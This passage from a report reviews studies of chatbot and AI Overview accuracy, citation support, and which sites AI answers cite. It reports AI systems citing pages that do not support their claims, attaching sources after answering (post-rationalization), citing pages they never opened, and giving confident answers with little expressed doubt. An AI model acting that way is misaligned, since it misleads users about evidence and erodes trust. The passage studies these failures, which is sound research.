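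The chatbots failed less often than the search engines and clearly debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. This is a strong result for chatbots because the scoring favoured search engines. A results page passed if it had one good link anywhere, even if many users would have opened a different one.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's summaries mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. An AI answer on a results page can therefore be less reliable than both a separate chatbot and the ordinary results. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Microsoft said its answers drew on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources. The questions NPR sent to Microsoft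 no longer produce a summary.

In part of Kale's study, however, models answered questions about recent changes more accurately from Google's results than from their own searches. Kale looked up the 288 questions on Google, had each model summarise the titles and short extracts of the top two results, and then had it answer from that summary with its own search tool off. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%, 19 to 25 points higher than when the same models used their own search tools. So Google's first two results usually contained enough to answer the question, and a person who read them might well have done better than someone who asked one of these models.

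Some of that gap exists because the Google version searched every time, while the models sometimes answered without searching. Kale also limited the models to two searches, and a current chatbot may run many more. Even so, the results suggest that chatbots are better than a list of links for judging a dubious claim, but that a good search engine can still be better for finding a fact that changed recently.

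What people learn from their research may matter more than the answers they are shown. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomised trials that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. On the topics they had researched, belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

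The trials covered chatbots in general, not only those that search the web, and the sessions were short. An average can also hide people who got a wrong answer and believed it. This is possible because just over a third of British adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

### Where the errors come from

Some answers are wrong because the chatbot never searches. In Kale's test, the models skipped the search for 6% to 12.5% of the questions about recent changes, despite wording such as "currently", and got all of those wrong. GPT-5-mini skipped it for 36 questions, which made up about 40% of its errors. In the voting test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the models probably also skipped the search when they gave answers without any citation, and only a third of those answers were complete.

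Even when the chatbot does search, it may use a poor query. Two people independently sorted a sample of the wrong answers that Kale's models gave after searching, according to cause. Poor queries caused 50% to 60% of the errors on the older facts, typically by leaving out a name or a date. For the three models with usable figures, they caused about 40% to 45% of the errors on recent changes.

A model that misses the right page on its first search often fails to find it by searching again. On questions about recent changes, Claude Sonnet was right 76% of the time when it searched once and 27% when it searched twice. This doesn't mean that the second search did harm, because harder questions are more likely to need one.

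A sensible query can still lead to an outdated or otherwise poor page. Kale blamed the sources for 40% to 48% of the failures on recent changes, compared with 23% to 40% on older facts. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006.

A better language model may not solve the problem of outdated pages. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election to fix a signature that officials could not verify, but for 2026 the deadline is five calendar days. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old deadline. Even GPT-5.5 got no more than 70% of the answers for Arizona fully right. But for Ohio and North Carolina, the best models scored above 80% and the worst around 30%, so the right information was available to a model that could find and interpret it.

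One remedy is to give the chatbot reliable data directly. By 20 October 2026, ChatGPT was receiving registration deadlines, voting locations and other requirements from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This works for elections because somebody maintains the data, but most subjects have no comparable source.

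Sometimes the chatbot finds a good page and misreads it. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini said that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Such mistakes were the least common kind in Kale's sample, at 11% to 17% of failures for nearly every model and set of questions. When the models found the right information, they usually used it correctly.

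The last kind of error is repeating false information from a web page. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

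This is most likely to happen when few reliable pages exist. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and good ones are scarce. Claude's results in the NPR test fit this pattern, since it cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Well-known falsehoods are easier for chatbots to reject. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, many of which journalists had already checked, the six models rejected the claim in 91% of their English answers.

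### Why these tests don't give an everyday error rate

Researchers choose questions on which they expect chatbots to differ or fail, since a test that every model passes is of little use to them. These results therefore don't show how likely a chatbot's next answer is to be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, and warn that their results don't represent the whole country. Every question in the NPR test was about a false story. Kale's second set contains only facts that had changed.

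A chatbot's measured error rate depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose that one question in 50 is about a rule that changed recently, and that a chatbot gets 40% of these wrong and 3% of all others. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.03, or just under 4%. A test made up only of questions about recently changed rules would give an error rate of 40%. Both figures are correct, but the second is almost no use for judging accuracy on an ordinary day's questions unless one also knows how often people ask about such rules.

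Even within the EBU's test, results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The headline figure would have been much lower if the test had included more questions like the second.

The measured error rate also depends on how answers are scored. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That is more than twice the rate in either of the voting tests. Forum AI asked about a wider range of political topics and counted every answer that had at least one error, so long answers had more chances to be counted. It also used its own AI model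 to judge the answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Hard questions are still useful for comparing chatbots with each other or with a search engine, as long as all of them get the same questions. Measuring how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use requires a sample of what people really ask. OpenAI came closest to this in 2025, when it checked answers to real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. It found at least one major false claim in 11.6% of responses from the standard version of GPT-5, 4.8% from the thinking version, and 20.6% from GPT-4o, the previous standard model. The models did not necessarily browse for every answer, and OpenAI has since replaced all three.

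## Do the cited pages support the answers?

The cited pages usually support the answers, but in recent large tests between a tenth and a third of claims or citations failed. More than half of the AI Overviews that researchers checked contained at least one unsupported claim.

Whether a cited page supports an answer is separate from whether the answer is true. Suppose the invented city museum is closed on Monday. A chatbot that says so but links to a page about parking fees has given a true answer with a citation that doesn't support it. If the chatbot instead says that the museum is open every day and links to the outdated tourist guide, the citation fully supports a false answer.

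### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose a chatbot gives this four-sentence answer about the museum:

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
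|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Mondays in winter. | Museum's visitor page | Yes |
| On other days it opens from 10 to 5. | Museum's visitor page | Yes |
| (same statement) | Page about parking fees | No |
| Admission is free on the first Sunday of the month. | None | – |
| The café closes at 4. | None | – |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statement, so precision is 67%.

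A chatbot can easily score well on either recall or precision alone. It could get high recall by attaching hundreds of pages to every sentence, but its precision would be very low. It could get perfect precision by citing one page correctly in a long answer and leaving everything else without a source. If two pages each support only half of a sentence but together support all of it, both count towards precision.

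Liu and colleagues used these measures to test four early services in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, and 34 crowd workers compared the answers with the cited pages. Every sentence that made a claim about the world needed a source, even if the claim seemed obvious. The workers also rated how useful each answer appeared, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Service | Recall | Precision | Apparent usefulness |
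|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%. Bing Chat had the most precise citations but seemed the least useful, while the service with the least precise citations seemed the most useful. Four services are too few to establish a rule, but copying is a plausible explanation for the pattern. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which makes a citation accurate even if the copied sentence doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

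Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reports on a different skill, identifying the article an excerpt comes from. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight services excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The services answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers.

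These rates are weak evidence about citations in ordinary answers, because few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation and some of the publishers had blocked the services' crawlers. Chen and Koudas's results also suggest that invented web addresses have since become rare. By 2026 the main problem was that chatbots cited real pages that did not support their answers.

### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

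The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to check Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

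Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains how the company got these figures. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview and converted it to text. It then collected the passages that the Overview cited. Most citations in AI Overviews link to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the Overviews in which every citation did and the passages could be found. GPT-5 judged whether each Overview was correct by comparing it with SimpleQA's reference answer. HallOumi++, a language model that Oumi built for the purpose, checked each claim in the Overview against the cited passages. An Overview failed this check if any of its claims was unsupported.

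The judges can make mistakes too. Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate Overviews, and estimated that the support judge was wrong in at most about 3% of cases, but 25 Overviews are too few to rule out a higher rate. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges, so it benefits from attention to this analysis.

The rise from 37% to 56% rests on much less evidence than the accuracy figures. According to Webb, it comes from the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. The percentages are shares of all 158 Overviews, although the newspaper described them as shares of the correct ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. With so few questions, the increase of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Support very probably fell on these questions, but the size of the drop is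 uncertain.

Oumi's larger sample for Gemini 3 alone had 1,609 questions. About 91% of those Overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited pages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims. The figure for whole Overviews is lower because every claim in an Overview has to be supported. Overviews had about three claims each, and if each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, 30% of Overviews (0.67³) would be fully supported.

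An Overview also counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it contained other errors. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

Google gave wrong answers both when its sources were imprecise or inconsistent and when a source had the correct information. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, it answered 1987, which is a year late. One of its three sources was a Facebook post that didn't date the opening, another was an imprecise travel blog, and the third was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

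### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter as many questions.

The errors in SimpleQA probably matter little. Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. A wrong reference answer also can't affect the judgment of whether a cited passage supports a claim, because the judge compares the claim only with the passage.

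Google's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and intended them for models without web access, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Ordinary searches may be easier to answer and to support with sources, so the 39% is a limited guide to everyday use. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why support fell between two rounds that used the same ones.

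Perhaps the most serious problem, which Google did not raise, is that Oumi's judge saw only the cited passages, page titles and addresses, whereas Gemini may have read the whole page. If the support for a claim was two paragraphs below the linked passage, Oumi counted the claim as unsupported, although a reader who kept scrolling would have found the support.

### A larger test with real searches

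Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) avoided both problems in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They took 55,393 trending searches from Google's lists in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 Overviews. They then compared claims with the full text of the cited pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and judged each one. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

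The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages conflicted. One Overview included the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the pages it cited described a flight around the Moon that does not enter orbit.

The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not download social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they could, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also distorted the results because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers' program fetched them.

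Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported, three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. The harder questions and the shorter passages probably account for much of the difference, and the judges differed too. But the share of Overviews with full support was similar, 41.9% for Xu and colleagues and 39% for Oumi, because the Overviews that Xu and colleagues tested had about 13 claims each, and so more chances of including an unsupported one. More than half of the Overviews in both tests contained an unsupported claim, but that group can include Overviews with one unsupported detail as well as those with no support at all. Xu and colleagues measured a single period, so their results can't confirm or refute the fall in support that Oumi reported.

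Chatbots seem to do worse than AI Overviews on harder questions. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from specialist forums to ten models with web search. A language model compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most of these cases, the claim appeared nowhere on the page. Models that represented their sources more faithfully tended to choose less suitable sources.

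If the remaining 69% of citations count as supporting, precision was slightly lower than the 74.5% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023. The two studies' questions and judges differ too much to conclude that citations have got worse, but there is no sign that they have improved as accuracy has. Sourcing was also the most common serious problem in the European Broadcasting Union's test.

### Why support can fall while accuracy rises

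A model that has learned more in training can answer more questions from memory. If it answers this way and then looks for a page to cite, its answers become more accurate, but its citations may not improve. Outsiders can't easily tell when this happens.

Researchers use the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and finding a source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a test for it using Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers from documents. The researchers copied a statement from the model's answer into an unrelated document and asked again. If the model cited that document, it was probably matching words rather than reporting where its answer came from.

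*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated this test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model got five passages per question and had to end every sentence with one citation. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

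The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements in the question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. None of these citations had pointed to the altered passage before the change, so the added words caused the switch. It is less certain that the model had answered from memory, because the altered passage now contained part of the answer, and a model that read all five passages might still have cited the wrong one.

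Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether the problem comes from training that rewards a model only for correct answers, regardless of whether its citations are honest. Three models trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B moved their citations about as often as the original did, though one was slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The training therefore didn't improve citations or make them much worse, at least in small models that were given the passages rather than having to search for them.

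Another possible cause is that models cite pages they have not opened. A search returns a short extract from each page, and the model can answer from the extracts alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched. In one such case, it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after his successor had taken over, and cited an old article on PayPal's website.

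The researchers then gave seven model set-ups identical search results. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their answers contained a citation that contradicted the answer, compared with 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened. Harder questions could explain that gap, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, accepted 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when it was given the page. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 when given the page, down from 16.

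Unread pages don't explain Oumi's result well, however, because they make answers and citations worse together. When questions asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations given with outdated answers contradicted those answers, compared with only 6 of the 694 given with current answers. Walters and colleagues counted only contradictions, so their method would miss a true statement that the cited page doesn't mention, which is the most common failure in AI Overviews.

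A simpler possibility is that Gemini 3's Overviews were more detailed than Gemini 2's. Each extra claim is one more that the cited pages might not support, while accuracy depends only on the answer to the question. None of these experiments used AI Overviews, so the cause of the fall in support there remains unknown.

### Pages that chatbots read but do not cite

Recall and precision cover only the pages that an answer cites. Other pages may have shaped the answer without being cited. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such pages using about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, they counted the relevant pages in the model's search log and subtracted those the model cited.

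Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models visited four and gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models probably read more pages than they cited, although the log lists two pages visited and two cited. About 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the log, which suggests that OpenAI removed most uncited pages from it.

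The researchers call the gap "exploitation" of the web, which is too strong a word for some of these pages. They assumed that every page in a log was relevant, but a model may open a page and find nothing useful, or find the same fact on five pages and reasonably cite only the best. A person using a search engine does the same. Still, the amount of credit depends partly on design, since some models added 0.19 citations for each additional page visited and others added 0.45 in response to identical questions.

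Strauss and colleagues propose that companies disclose a standard record of each search, listing the queries, the pages retrieved and the pages cited. This would help publishers negotiate payment and let researchers check for missing sources. It would not show which pages influenced a particular sentence, because a page in the record may have had no effect on the answer.

### Wrong citations still raise trust

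In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as inflation and vaccines. They added links to some of the answers at random, and some of those links were invented or broken. Links made people trust the answers more and want to share them more, and invalid links had as large an effect as valid ones. The effect was greater among people without a college degree. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

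By contrast, highlighting passages to show how certain the model was about them lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting indicated high confidence. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has more reason to add links than to flag uncertainty.

People can sometimes tell that a link is wrong. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 participants ask ChatGPT their own questions, and gave some of them links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with no links. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. They checked the links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. Doubt may have made them check, so this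 doesn't prove that checking reduced their trust.

In both experiments, people said they trusted an answer more when it had a citation, whether or not the citation supported the answer. Both experiments took place in artificial settings.

### Would a citation for every claim help?

One remedy is to attach each citation to a single claim, ideally with a link to the exact passage. If a link comes at the end of a paragraph, the reader can't tell which statements it covers. Even a single sentence can contain claims that need different sources. Liu and colleagues give the example that cups can be made of glass or plastic, where one source may support the claim about glass and another the claim about plastic.

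More precise links make citations quicker to check, but not necessarily correct. Most links in AI Overviews already lead to a particular passage, but Oumi's judge found no support for a third of the claims. Khan and Bhuyan required a citation for every sentence, and their model still moved its citations to match a few pasted words. If readers rarely check the links, putting one beside every claim may mainly make unsupported claims look better researched.

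It is better for software to check claim-level citations before the user sees the answer. The chatbot could run a judge like Oumi's on each claim and, if the claim fails, search again, remove it or mark it as unsupported. This would take extra time and computing power, and the judge would need the full page to avoid rejecting supported claims. Developers could also reward accurate citations during training, as Khan and Bhuyan recommend. The reward would also have to count usefulness, or a model could earn it by copying well-sourced sentences that don't answer the question, as Bing Chat did in 2023.

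## Which websites do chatbots cite, and can the choice be manipulated?

AI answers mostly cite different pages from the ones an ordinary search returns for the same question, and a chatbot often changes its sources when asked again. Companies and political groups can get their own pages cited, but most of the page changes consultants sell for this purpose seem to make little difference.

### How much the sources overlap

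Researchers usually compare two lists of sources by their Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = pages on both lists / all different pages on the two lists

Suppose Google returns ten links about the city museum and an AI answer cites ten pages, three of which are among Google's links. The two lists share 3 of 17 different pages, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Scores can look low even when the overlap is large, since two lists of ten that share half their pages score only 0.33.

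Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, also found an average similarity of 0.18, between Google's ordinary links and its AI Overviews. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries, including real searches, shopping queries and questions for debate, and compared the sources in the first page of links, the Overview and the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. For the 7,439 queries where all three gave sources, the similarity between Gemini and the ordinary links was 0.16. Between Gemini and the Overviews it was only 0.11, although Google builds the Overviews with a Gemini model. Each gave about nine or ten sources on average, so list length doesn't explain the difference.

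Search engines' results overlapped little even before chatbots. *On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results* (2011) compared the top ten results of conventional search engines and most often found two or three pages in common, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. Google's links overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with the sources cited by Google's own Overviews (0.23) or by Gemini (0.21). By this measure, switching from Google to Bing changes a reader's sources more than reading the Overview does.

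AI answers from different companies may overlap even less. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, put 15 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. In 85% of the comparisons between two services, the two cited no pages in common. But all 15 prompts were about one kind of marketing software, and Tannenbaum's company sells citation monitoring. Different pages can still come from the same websites. Chen and Koudas found that almost none of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were in Google's top 50, but about half came from websites that appeared there.

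Search companies' AI answers also tend to cite the companies' own sites. Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more often than the ordinary results listed them. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu-owned sites dominated the sources of Baidu's AI answers, while Google's sources were more mixed.

### Are the sources smaller or less reliable?

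In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared AI Overviews with ordinary results on a much larger scale. They ran nearly 12,000 real queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, simulating users in up to 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million sets of results.

The queries stayed the same, so any change came from Google. Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229, and in the United States the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid, the share rose from 1% to 66% worldwide, though there were only 74 such queries. Half of the Overviews about Covid gave references, compared with 92% of the others. Aral and colleagues link the change on Covid to Donald Trump's reversal of the previous government's policy on misinformation, but two snapshots aren't enough to establish why Google made it.

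Researchers report that Google's AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 busiest websites, and less often to little-visited ones, than ordinary search results did. The text of the Overviews was also less varied. They cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

The credibility finding uses only the domains rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores news and other media outlets on failed fact checks, sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness. These were just 21% of the domains in the ordinary results and 19% of those in the Overviews. Aral and colleagues also merged the website's "medium" and "low" grades into one "low" category. With millions of results, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

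Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings but reported medium and low credibility grades separately. They asked what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. About half of the sources had a rating. Of these, 10.6% in ordinary results had a medium or low grade, compared with 11.4% in Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Very few had a low grade (0.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%, respectively). The Overviews' sources were therefore only slightly worse than the ordinary links. Gemini relied more than ordinary search on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and on Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia. In their test of false stories spread by foreign governments, NPR and NewsGuard found that state-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at about the same rate in AI answers' citations as in search links.

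The finding about variety is harder to interpret. Aral and colleagues turned each passage into an embedding and measured how far apart the passages were:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of passages

If three passages have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the variety is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.2. The passages were the extracts under each link for ordinary results, and the sentences or bullet points for an Overview. The gap remained after a program paraphrased both kinds of text to even out their style. Lower variety doesn't necessarily mean fewer points of view, because the sentences of one answer naturally stay on one subject, whereas ten extracts may include several from pages that have little to do with the question.

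The two studies disagree about the size of the websites cited. Grossman and colleagues found that 37.8% of ordinary results came from the 1,000 most popular websites, 1.3 percentage points more than for Overviews and 9.9 points more than for Gemini. The gap was wider at the top of the list, where the share was 52.7% for ordinary results, 40.0% for Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. The studies used different queries, countries and popularity rankings, any of which could explain the disagreement. Even in the data of Aral and colleagues, a slightly larger share of the Overviews' domains (23.3%, against 21.2%) was too obscure to appear in the popularity ranking. It is therefore unclear whether Overviews favour large or small websites, but Gemini seems to draw on smaller ones.

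Publishers' own choices explain part of Gemini's preference. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, all of which had used robots.txt to block Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of Gemini. Overviews also cited websites with this block less often than ordinary results listed them, although the block doesn't apply to Overviews. Grossman and colleagues could not explain this difference.

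### Why the citations change on every run

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a chatbot can write different search queries each time someone asks the same question. Different queries return different candidate pages, and the model then chooses a few of them, again partly at random.

Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time. The similarity between the two sets of results was 0.78 for ordinary links, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, altered the Overviews' sources considerably more than they altered the ordinary links.

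Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated 200 queries on each of three consumer topics every day for nine days. The typical similarity between the citations from two runs of the same query was 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's search and about 0.30 for Gemini, even when two different pages from one website counted as a match. Sielinski also repeated the queries about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, and the citations still changed. Few web pages change that fast, so most of the variation came from the services.

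Citations also drift over longer periods. Chen and Koudas studied why ChatGPT cited some pages of a website more than others over 90 days. Of the variation between pages in a given fortnight, 40% persisted two weeks later, but only 14% persisted after ten weeks. Citations also differ between a chatbot's app and its website. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, compared the two for four Chinese chatbots and found that only about half of the cited domains overlapped.

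A single test is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot cites a particular website. If the chatbot cites the museum's page in 40% of runs, one run has a 60% chance of missing the page, while five independent runs have an 8% chance of missing it every time (0.6⁵).

Rankings of websites have the same problem. In one sample of 200 answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%. Sielinski, who works for an AI-visibility company, calculated uncertainty ranges of 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4% to 8% for Runner's World, and concluded that the sample was too small to show which is ahead. Tom's Guide was consistently the most cited in the repeated samples, though, so the single sample did have the order right.

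Averages over many questions are more stable. In Sielinski's data, individual websites moved up and down, but the pattern of a few websites cited very often and many cited rarely stayed almost the same. An audit that reports what share of cited pages are of a certain kind is therefore more dependable than one that names the most-cited websites, at least until the company changes its model or index.

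### Machine-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimated how many of the pages that chatbots cite were written by AI. They entered 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and a detection program called Pangram classified about 16% of those as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

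The true share may well be higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages that chatbots cited, about 23% of all the cited pages would be machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, and none disclosed the use of AI.

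The researchers did not check whether the machine-written pages were accurate. They also did not test ordinary search results, so the 16% may simply reflect how much of the web is now machine-written. One website with 28 flagged pages calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", so in those cases one AI system was citing another's output.

Most of the machine-written pages were on obscure websites. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia and a US government archive of medical papers, received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the machine-written pages. Most domains (59%) were cited only once. A chatbot that cites many small websites gives its users a wider range of sources, but nobody is likely to have checked most of those sites.

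### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some American political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite them and published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source mentioned in the text.

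ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With only 24 answers from each chatbot, smaller differences between them could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the models. The prompts concerned subjects connected with these sites, so the combined figure of 48.2% is a poor estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

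NPR found a similar network a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon belonged to a group of 37 sites promoting mostly Democratic candidates, and NPR could not identify who ran them. In NPR's test of competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

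The Beacon labelled its stories as news articles in the page's source code, which people rarely see but software can read. Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the sites, so a search system can exclude them.

### Generative engine optimization

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. The equivalent for AI answers, called generative engine optimization, is rewriting a page so that chatbots are more likely to cite it. Consultants commonly recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions, a summary box, the author's name or structured data (code that labels the parts of a page for software).

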